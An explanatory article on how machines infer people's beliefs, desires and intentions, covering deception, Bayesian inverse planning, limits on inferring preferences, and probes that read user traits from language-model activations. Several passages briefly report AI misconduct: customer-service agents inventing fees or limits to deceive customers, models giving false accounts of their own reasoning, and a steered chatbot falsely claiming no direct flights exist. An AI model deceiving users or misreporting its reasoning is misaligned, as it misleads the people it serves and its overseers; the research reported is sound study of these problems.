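# How accurately machines model other minds, and when to trust the intentions they predict

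## What it means for a machine to model a mind

A machine models a mind when it estimates what someone believes, wants, feels or intends, usually to predict what that person will do next. Robots that work beside people, programs that negotiate and assistants that answer customers all need some version of this ability. Most of the vocabulary comes from psychology and philosophy, where researchers studied the ability in people and apes first.

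Suppose a customer calmly tells a shop's automated assistant that her kettle is broken and she wants a refund. From her words and even tone, the assistant correctly predicts that she will turn down a replacement and accept the money on her card within the week. It also concludes that she is reporting a real fault and gives her the refund, but she knows that the kettle works.

Every prediction that anyone could have checked during the conversation was correct. The assistant was also right that the customer wanted a refund. But it was wrong about what she believed about the kettle, and so it missed that she intended to collect money the shop did not owe her. An honest customer with a broken kettle would have used much the same words and tone, and might also have turned down the replacement. Even after a long run of correct predictions about behaviour, the assistant could not have known which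 of these two customers it was dealing with.

A mental state is a belief, desire, intention or feeling that one agent attributes to another. The observer is the agent that models another, in this case the assistant, and the target is the person or agent it models, in this case the customer. The target's display is whatever she says, shows or does, whether or not it matches the mental state behind it. It includes her tone as well as her words, and would also include a photograph of the kettle or a pause before she answers a question.

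Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called such a system of inferences a theory because the states can't be observed directly and the system yields predictions about behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a man in a cage trying to get at some bananas. They paused each film near its end and let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution to his problem. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

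Premack and Woodruff suggested that Sarah, a chimpanzee, inferred that the man wanted the bananas and had some knowledge of how to get them. They wanted to know whether an animal attributes mental states at all, and they put off testing whether her inferences were accurate or complete because they thought it too difficult at the time. A shop that lets a machine decide on refunds needs to know whether the machine's inferences about customers are accurate and complete.

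### The display, the state and the purpose

An observer can be right about some of these things and wrong about others: the display and the behaviour that follows it, the state behind the display, and the target's purpose in producing it. Premack and Woodruff sketched some scenes of pretending that show this. In one, a hungry man ignores fruit that is out of reach until a second person leaves, and then gives it his full attention. In another, a man who is not hungry jumps again and again for an apple. He has noticed Burt, a chimpanzee who is good at escaping, creeping along the wall towards the door. The man's sudden interest in the apple fools Burt, who runs past him and is caught.

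An observer of the man with the apple could describe his jumping perfectly and predict another jump. Having watched him eat lunch, it could also rule out hunger as the reason, but still think he was exercising. To get his purpose right, it would have to connect the jumping with Burt.

A purpose is itself a mental state, an intention, so the division is not exact. It is still useful because the purpose of a deceptive display concerns somebody else's mind. The jumping man wants Burt to think he is busy, and the customer wants the assistant to think the kettle is broken. To infer her purpose correctly, the assistant has to represent what she wants it to believe, which takes one more layer than representing what she believes about kettles. Premack and Woodruff left such layered inferences out of their study, and remarked that even people grow uncomfortable after about four layers.

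"Accurate" means something different in each case. For behaviour, it means that the target did what the observer predicted, which can be checked against the transcript within minutes. But a choice that looks like a prediction may express a preference instead. When the man in the films was Keith, Sarah's favourite trainer, she chose the photograph of a good outcome on eight trials out of eight. When he was an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection, she did so on two out of eight. Premack and Woodruff thought she might be choosing what she would like to see happen, in which case it would be a mistake to score her choices as forecasts.

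An inferred mental state is accurate if it matches what the target believed, wanted or felt at the time. Evidence of such a match is harder to find. Even if an engineer finds that the kettle works, the customer may have believed it was broken because she had plugged it into a dead socket. Premack and Woodruff designed a test to address this difficulty. A judge looks at a face through a porthole, either for a comfortable length of time or only for an instant, and then picks the matching photograph. They proposed having Sarah sort only the trials in which the judge picked correctly. Because the outcome is always the same, an observer that looks only at success cannot tell a judge who knew the face from one who guessed correctly.

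A model is accurate about the target's purpose if it correctly identifies what she was trying to bring about by the display. That depends partly on facts a transcript does not contain, such as whether she would have called the kettle broken if no money had depended on it. Her own later account may be the best evidence anyone gets, but she has an obvious reason to slant it.

### What counts as deception

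Deception is getting someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to gain by it. The traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. It doesn't require gain, so it covers a surprise party as well as a fraud. Both definitions require that the other party believe the falsehood. If the assistant had disbelieved the customer and refused to pay, she would have lied to it without deceiving it.

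An honest mistake fails the definition because the speaker believes what she says. The customer with the dead socket gives the assistant a false belief and costs the shop the same money, but her display matches her state. Premack and Woodruff built an experiment on this contrast. A chimpanzee has to find food in one of 100 closed containers and gets advice from one of two trainers. The trainer in the red hat was present when someone hid the food and always points to a wrong container. The trainer in the green hat was in another room and is guessing, so with 100 containers he is almost always wrong too. Their advice is about equally bad, and the chimpanzee can work out what each trainer knew only by noticing who was there when the food was hidden. The experiment was still running when Premack and Woodruff published, so they had no result to report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of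 Philosophy, some philosophers allow that a person can deceive by mistake, while many others require intention and use "mislead" for the wider class that includes mistakes.

A joke also fails the definition, because the speaker does not intend anyone to believe the false thing he says. But phrasing a statement as a joke does not rule out deception. In the encyclopedia's example, a con artist in a cheap bar says, as if joking, that of course he is a billionaire, hoping that his mark will take him for a rich man travelling incognito. He is deceiving the mark, or trying to, because he intends the false belief.

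Whether keeping a secret counts as deception is more contentious. On one view it doesn't, because it leaves others ignorant without giving them a false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 paper the encyclopedia discusses, disagreed and counted preventing someone from learning a truth as a negative sort of deception. Joseph Ellin's position, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, is more useful for the refund case. For him, deliberately withholding information is deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. A customer who never mentions that she dropped her kettle is keeping a secret if the shop refunds every return. But if the shop pays only for manufacturing faults, and she sends a photograph of the crack and lets the assistant conclude that the kettle was defective,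 she is deceiving it.

As that photograph suggests, people can deceive without saying anything false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Our customer could similarly say that her kettle has not boiled since Tuesday, which is true if she put it back in its box that day. An observer that checks statements against facts will find nothing wrong with either statement.

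Counting deceptions may require a narrower definition. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) covers the refund case with the roles reversed, so that automated customer-service agents deceive the customers. Under its scoring rules, an invented fee, deadline or system limitation counts as a false claim, even if the agent is right that the customer isn't owed a refund. Omissions, true statements and steering the customer elsewhere do not count. Such rules are probably easier to apply consistently than a full definition of deception, and they would not classify Mary as deceptive.

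### What an observer has to go on

An observer has access to the target's behaviour and its context, but not to the target's mental state. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* attributes this problem to an asymmetry in how people know thoughts. They mostly know their own without inference, but they learn about another person's through that person's behaviour. Better instruments would not remove the asymmetry. A camera that picks up a tremor in the customer's hand gives the assistant more behaviour to interpret. A. J. Ayer judged even telepathy "no better than the telephone", because if one person came to have another's experience, it would simply be an experience of his own.

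Only part of this problem matters for machines that model people. Anita Avramides distinguishes a "thick" problem, whether other people have minds or merely move as if they did, from a "thin" one, which is that people are sometimes deceived about what another person is thinking or feeling. The thick problem occupied philosophers for much of the twentieth century, but the shop can ignore it, because nobody handling a refund doubts that the customer has beliefs about her kettle. The shop needs to know which beliefs she has. Dan Zahavi adds that in everyday life people also want to know why others think and feel as they do, which includes the purpose of a display as well as the state behind it.

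Because honest and dishonest customers behave alike, a machine has to infer their intentions largely from context, and it can easily rely on context too much. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for the safety risks that AI agents acquire from their stored memories, gives two refund policies as examples of what can go wrong. One automatically declines refund-only requests from any account that has returned more than 15% of its purchases, because a forum post claimed that such customers are always after free goods. The other approves small claims, under 15 to 20 yuan, without investigation. Neither policy involves a model of the person making the request, since the first infers intent from the return rate alone and the second ignores intent.

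### Two kinds of machine observer

Many of these machines are language models, which are programs that engineers have trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A language model answers a question by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers usually train it further to make its answers more useful. Text contains a great deal about minds, since novelists narrate their characters' thoughts and people write about their own feelings. But the model learns from the writing, and a written report of a feeling is just another display.

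Some observers, including language models, learn from a very large number of examples what tends to follow what, without being given a list of possible beliefs and desires. This can be enough to predict many of the choices people make. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes Maia, a chess program that learned from human players. In positions with several sensible moves, Maia predicts a person's move about half the time, without explicitly reasoning about what the player is thinking. Researchers use theory-of-mind tests to try to find out whether language models go further and represent mental states internally.

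Other observers use an explicit model of rational action. Their designers list the goals and beliefs that a target might have and assume that people act sensibly given those goals and beliefs. The program then searches for the goals and beliefs that would have made the observed actions sensible, a procedure called inverse planning. For the kettle, the designers might list a customer who wants a refund and believes the kettle is broken, and another who wants a refund and believes it works.

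An observer that infers what others think and want can be hard to tell from one that only learns regularities in their behaviour. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. He may have worked out what she wants, or he may open doors out of habit, and neither she nor a bystander can see which. Researchers have the same difficulty with apes. *Chimpanzee minds* sets out the hypothesis that a chimpanzee groups pursed lips and bristling hair under a general concept of "threat display" and expects a charge to follow. It is a separate question whether the chimpanzee also thinks the other animal is angry. People still dispute whether an observer that only learns such regularities understands anyone.

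Either kind of machine could have refunded the customer whose kettle worked, but the fix would differ. An observer with an explicit model may have had no dishonest customers on its list of possibilities, or may have given them too low a probability. A designer can inspect that list and change it. An observer that learned from data may have been trained on thousands of calm refund requests, nearly all from people whose kettles were broken. It has no list to correct, and more examples of the same sort would make it more confident in its mistake.

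## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

A planner is a program that takes a goal and works out which actions would serve it. Inverse planning runs this process in reverse, starting from observed actions and calculating a probability for each candidate goal. Anyone with the program can check how it arrived at these probabilities.

### From an action to a probability

The designer's list of possible goals and beliefs forms the observer's hypothesis space. Each entry has a prior, which is the probability the observer gives it before the target has done anything. When the target acts, the observer works out how likely that action would have been under each entry, assuming that the target acts roughly rationally. It multiplies each likelihood by the prior and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. This is Bayes' rule:

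P(state | action) ∝ P(action | state) × P(state)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and stands in for the final division.

Suppose someone is crossing a square with two exits, A and B, and an observer starts by giving each a probability of 0.5 of being the person's goal. A person heading for A steps towards A with probability 0.8 and towards B with probability 0.2, and a person heading for B does the opposite. When the walker steps towards A, the observer multiplies each exit's starting probability by the probability of that step, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Dividing 0.4 by the sum of the two results gives A a probability of 0.8. After a second step towards A, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability of A rises to 0.94. If nine in ten people leave by B, the observer should start A at 0.1 instead, and the same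 two steps raise it only to 0.64.

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 usually come from a formula known as the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

P(action | state) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is how well it serves the target's goal, minus the time and effort it takes. The parameter β sets how reliably the target picks the best action. When β is zero, the target chooses at random, and at very high values it rarely errs. Researchers call 1/β the temperature. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) describe β as controlling how likely the target is to leave the rational path for unexplained reasons.

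If a step in the right direction is worth one unit more than a step in the wrong one, a β of about 1.4 gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With a β of 0.5, two steps towards A would raise the probability that A is the goal to only 0.73, while a β of 5 would raise it above 0.9999. The steps are the same in each case, so much of the observer's confidence comes from a number the designer chose or fitted.

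The final division causes trouble when the true goal is missing from the list. If the walker is heading for a café just short of exit A, the observer becomes surer of A with every step, because the probabilities of the listed goals must sum to one. If two entries make an action equally likely, seeing that action doesn't change their relative probabilities. For example, suppose an assistant starts with a 0.95 probability that a customer is honest, and the customer calmly reports a broken kettle. If dishonest customers would send the same message just as often as honest ones, the probability stays at 0.95.

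### Watching aliens in a maze

A woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, finished an errand such as posting a letter, or be moving erratically. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) built a version of their model for each explanation and compared them with people's judgments. The simplest version assumes one fixed goal and treats every detour as noise. Another lets the goal change with a fixed probability after each step, and a third allows a subgoal on the way to the final one. They also tested a rule of thumb that involves hardly any planning, which assumes the goal is probably whatever the person last moved towards.

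In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. Baker and colleagues told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals. A wall stood in its way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the alien walked around a wall with a gap, they rated one of the goals, B, as less likely than when it took the same path around a solid wall, because an alien heading for B could have gone straight through the gap. An inverse planner makes the same adjustment because it compares the path taken with the paths that would make sense for each goal.

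In the second experiment, 16 participants watched a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw an alien complete one or more journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. A single detour may be an accident, but an alien that passes through the same out-of-the-way spot from several starting places probably wants something there.

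The table gives the average correlation between each version and the participants' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Baker and colleagues tested each version on data held back from the fitting (cross-validation), so that the more flexible versions would not score higher just because they had more parameters to adjust.

| Version of the model | Goal, judged while watching | Goal, judged in hindsight | Future route |
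|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals allowed | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version reached at least 0.95 in every experiment, but which version was best varied between experiments. The version with changing goals did well until it had to predict new routes. It had treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes at arbitrary moments. A designer who does not know what sort of goals the targets have would need to include several sorts and use the evidence to choose between them.

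In the first experiment, the rule of thumb's correlation with participants' ratings came within 0.01 of the best inverse planner's. All four models made similar predictions for most of the animations and differed on only a few. In some of these, the alien had passed the wall and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had gone around the wall instead of through the gap. The rule of thumb rated them about equally because it ignored the earlier part of the path. A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that an observer reasons about plans, and the few cases where the methods disagree are more informative.

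A high correlation also does not show that β is right. In the 2007 version of the first experiment, the correlation for the fixed-goal model stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 while β rose from 0.25 to 4. In 2009, the best-fitting values for the winning versions were 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the low value in the second may reflect their instructions, which told onlookers that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. If so, β partly reflected what the onlookers had been told about the aliens. The correlations measure agreement with onlookers, so a model that shared the onlookers' mistakes would score higher.

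### Adding what the target believes

The aliens could see the whole maze, so the model could assume that their beliefs were true. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spaces for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

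Sixteen participants judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, though there is no Mexican truck in the scene. The model reaches the same answer by scoring combinations of a desire and a belief. A student who liked Korean food best would have had no reason to walk past it, and one who liked Lebanese best would not have turned back. If he wanted Mexican food but was sure that the truck had not come, he would not have gone to look. His route makes most sense if he wanted Mexican food and thought he might find it around the corner.

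The formula is longer than before because it has to include what he could see and how seeing it changed his mind:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | actions) ∝ P(actions | updated beliefs, desires) × P(updated beliefs | percepts, initial beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(initial beliefs, desires, situation)

A percept is what the target sees from where he stands. The first factor on the right is the softmax rule again, with β fitted to the participants' judgments. The second and third express the assumptions that he sees whatever is in his line of sight and revises his beliefs sensibly, and the last is the prior.

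Because the formula includes the situation, an observer can also learn about the world from the student's actions. Suppose the observer cannot see the far space either. If the student goes around the building and does not come back, the observer can conclude that he found a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one. The second experiment asked participants to make this kind of inference.

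Baker and colleagues report that the model accurately captured participants' judgments in both experiments, which were again inferences about an animated figure. They also compared it with weaker models. One assumed that the student's beliefs always match reality, and it could not reproduce the joint judgments about what he wanted and what he believed. Another assumed that walking takes no effort, which removes the reason to expect efficient routes. A third predicted ratings directly from features of his movement, without modeling his mind, using 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

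The student's effort revealed his belief because it would have been wasted if he had believed something else. Our customer's refund request takes about the same few words whether she thinks the kettle is broken or knows that it works, so it is weak evidence of what she believes, even for a model that represents beliefs as well as this one does. A step that only an honest customer would bother with, such as posting the kettle to a repairer first, would be stronger evidence.

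### Targets who plan badly

The softmax rule treats each departure from the best action as an isolated slip. People also make more systematic mistakes, such as locking themselves out of the house because they did not think about the keys before closing the door. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents an inverse planner that allows for such errors. In its model, the agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, and may occasionally do something other than what it planned. The agent also plans only a limited number of steps ahead, acts on that partial plan and then plans again. The model draws the number of steps at random each time to allow for both hasty and careful planning.

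The first of their two experiments used a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and single-use keys. In one animation, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors between it and the red gem, without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. The participants (18 in the final analysis) recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they knew it would never get there. At the same moment, the softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. That model works out the consequences of every move in advance, so it treats wasting the key as unlikely for an agent that wants the red gem. The new model was highly confident in the red gem, as people were.

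In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one animation it spelled "paer" and later corrected this to "pear". The 27 participants in the analysis settled on "pear" once all four letters were stacked, despite the wrong order. The softmax model gave more weight to words such as "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The new model's correlation with human judgments was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, the highest of the models tested in each case.

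Models that allowed only for slips of action did slightly better than the richer model when the agent with the gems just took a few false steps. With the blocks, the softmax model also agreed closely with people about short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this was because the agent could undo each bad plan in one or two moves, which made it look like noise. The richer model corrects the tendency to treat a failed plan as evidence for a different goal. But it still depends on a fixed list of goals, and its designers have to anticipate the kinds of mistakes people make. None of these kinds covers a target who deliberately takes a wrong step to mislead an observer.

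Participants could often infer a goal without being able to explain what had gone wrong. When there was a mistake, 81% of them noticed it in the gem task and 70% in the block task, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

An observer that allows for mistakes can explain any action in more ways. The agent stuck at the second door may have wanted the red gem and planned badly, or it may have wanted to get stuck and planned well. Almost anyone would reject the second explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the agent's behaviour does not justify rejecting it.

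Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which describes how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes her biases and blind spots. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so it can predict her perfectly and has nothing more to learn from watching her. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

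They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, but each leads Alice to call when combined with the corresponding way of judging what Bob holds.

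Watching Alice play other hands would help, for instance one in which she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that an observer would also need assumptions about people to interpret those hands. Their more general construction applies to any hand because it reverses both the reward function and the planner. An Alice who wants to lose money, but reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that, plays exactly like an Alice who wants to win money and plays accordingly. An observer could therefore predict her every call and fold and still have her preferences backwards.

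Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's actions does not reliably identify what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Reversing both adds very little to that length. Some absurd explanations are even shorter than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that at each moment she values exactly the action she is taking. A realistic account has to include many details about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

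This second argument is weaker than the first. It relies on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has precisely defined what counts as reasonable. The claim that realistic accounts are longer than absurd ones also rests on qualitative reasoning, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. But rejecting the conjecture does not rule out the reversed Alice, whose description is about as short as the realistic one.

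Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring preferences may still be possible. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as sensible behavior, and hope that a minimal set would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

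In the example with two exits, a modest assumption lets the observer infer the walker's goal. Suppose the observer allows for a perverse walker, who steps away from his goal with probability 0.8. If it considers perverse and sensible walkers equally common, the probability that the goal is A stays at 0.5 however many steps the walker takes towards A. If it instead assumes that 95% of walkers are sensible, two steps towards A raise that probability to about 0.90. More steps would bring it closer to 0.95 but never above it, because a sensible walker going to A and a perverse one going to B take the same path. Watching for longer therefore can't make the observer more confident of the goal than it was that the walker is sensible.

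### When the model of human choice is wrong

Any assumption about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much error that causes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers that know which kind of irrationality a person has with observers that always assume the softmax rule. Irrationality sometimes made a person's preferences easier to infer. Wrongly assuming the softmax rule made inference less accurate, and did so far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a grid has one reward at the bottom and another at the top, and the person looks no more than four steps ahead. She heads for the bottom because she cannot see the top. An observer using the softmax rule assumes that she has considered both rewards, so it concludes that the bottom one must be worth nearly as much to her as the top one, or more.

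Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, produce a large error in the inferred reward. They prove that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, for any set of observed actions there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person is artificial, because the proof constructs them by altering their behaviour only at the exact actions the observer happened to see.

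Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under one further condition, the expected error in the reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour, so a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The condition is roughly that preferences respond to rewards in an orderly way, so that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla does not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but it fails in a simple navigation problem they describe. In tests with simulated biases and with demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

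This doesn't contradict the example of the short-sighted person, since a model that credits her with unlimited foresight is more than slightly wrong. It also doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model of the person would single out one reward function, and treat whether it would as a separate question. Learning people's biases from data, instead of assuming them, has also proved hard. According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations across similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge.

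Some mistakes in the model matter more than others. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an observer that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error in that assumption, while one that uses the softmax rule is robust to many kinds. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) But none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how much the target discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to. Suppose the customer accepts half her money today when she could have had all of it next month. An assistant that assumes she is patient will infer that she cares little about the money, when she may need it this week. And if she clicks "exchange" because she thinks the button leads to refunds, an assistant that assumes she knows what it does will wrongly infer that she wants an exchange.

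A wrong temperature does less harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that an observer with the wrong β can still recover the right ordering of the target's options. This was true of the two exits, where changing β from 0.5 to 5 raised the probability of A from 0.73 to above 0.9999, but A was ahead of B throughout. An observer can therefore name the right goal and be badly wrong about how sure it should be. A shop that refunds automatically whenever the assistant is 99% confident would be relying on the confidence level, which is the part of the answer most sensitive to β.

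*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred preferences passes a chosen limit. To apply these conditions, a designer would have to know how far real customers depart from the model. Skalse and Abate think the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models.

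## What language models represent about the people they talk to

Unlike an inverse planner, a language model has no list of goals and beliefs for its designer to inspect. If it estimates how old a customer is or how annoyed she feels, that estimate is somewhere among the thousands of numbers the model computes as it processes her message, and researchers have to find out which numbers encode it.

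### How predicting text captures the writer

A language model predicts text better if it picks up clues about who is writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer, who will phrase her replies differently from a satisfied one. Suppose a customer's message breaks off after "I have now written to you". If the earlier sentences were irritable, "three times" is a more likely continuation than "to say thank you". Because training adjusts the model to improve such predictions, the model may learn to track the writer's mood, age or schooling, even though nobody labelled them.

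A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a row of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer, using the earlier tokens. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each row holds 5,120 numbers. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final row, so anything about the writer that affects the prediction must be present in that row in some form.

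In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read a model's activations to find out what it represents about the user. Asking the model would be easier, but they point out that language models often give convincing, false accounts of their own reasoning.

### Reading a trait with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

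P(trait | activations) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers record the activations for many conversations in which they already know the user's trait, fit the weights, and test the probe on conversations they held back. This does not change the language model. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might infer the trait on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the language model.

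Chen and colleagues trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could not find real conversations labelled with these traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which a user with a given trait talks to an assistant. The instructions for gender, for example, told the model to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender. The researchers then added the start of a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. The best probes chose the right category 94% to 98% of the time on the 20% of conversations held out from training. The age probe had four categories, so guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time.

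The accuracy means that the trait can be recovered from the activations, not that the model has inferred anything about the user. The words she typed also affect the activations, and those words alone may be enough to reveal the trait. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a preprint, measured how much the words reveal by training classifiers on the same conversations using only counts of short runs of words and letters, with no language model involved.

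| Trait | Guessing the commonest category | Wording alone (Garg) | Probe (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

All four probes' accuracies fall within the margin of error of the classifier that used only the wording. Chen and colleagues found that their probes did better in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. They may be right, but the accuracy figures can't show whether they are, because the fictional users had been told to show their traits and did so. When Garg trained the word counts on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes its characters. Garg concludes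 that the published accuracies neither establish that the model represents its users nor rule it out.

Garg proposes reporting a probe's score as a share of the room it had for improvement:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score a classifier gets from the wording alone, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. For age, the floor is already 0.98, so there is almost nothing left to recover. Other probes do well on this measure. One set, published in 2023, reads from a model's activations whether a statement is true. After training on statements that compare numbers, these probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where the wording classifier was at chance (49%). With a ceiling of 1, they recovered 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling. A cue in the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with judging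 translations, so testing a probe on a different kind of text is a much better check than testing it on held-out text of the same kind.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A model's activations may contain information that never affects its answers. To test whether information about the user's traits does affect them, Chen and colleagues changed the activations while the model answered questions. They used a probe's weights as a direction, for instance from lower to higher socioeconomic status, and pushed the activations along it in ten of the model's layers. For each trait, they pushed one way and then the other on 30 questions, and asked GPT-4 which answer in each pair suited which kind of user. GPT-4 matched 93% to 100% of the pairs correctly, depending on the trait.

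Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's own message, without the added sentence. These were slightly less accurate at identifying the user's traits but better at changing the chatbot's answers. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

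This is better evidence than accuracy that the model uses the directions. It doesn't show how much they matter in ordinary use, since a deliberate push may be stronger than anything a user's message would produce.

### From fictional users to real ones

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displays the probes' estimates during a conversation, and tested it with 19 people who asked for advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The estimates improved as people wrote more, and after six turns they were right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education.

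That figure is less impressive than it looks because all 19 participants were adults with at least a college degree, and 11 were women. A dashboard that showed "adult, college-educated, female" to everyone would have been right about 86% of the time, provided that neither of the two participants over 35 was over 64. The probes were also less accurate for women (59% over all turns) than for men (70%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses. The dashboard labeled him female, which was wrong about him but correctly showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman.

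*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used far more conversations with real people who had reported their own traits. One collection has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and another has 26,521 with people in India and the United States. Probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. Their best scores were around 40 out of 100 when choosing among all the categories, and around 70 when choosing between two equally common ones, where guessing would get about 50.

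Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to state each user's traits after reading a conversation from the first collection. It beat always guessing the most common group only for gender (59 against 50) and English proficiency (70 against 59). For education, it scored 33 against 60. It tended to label users as male, young and native speakers.

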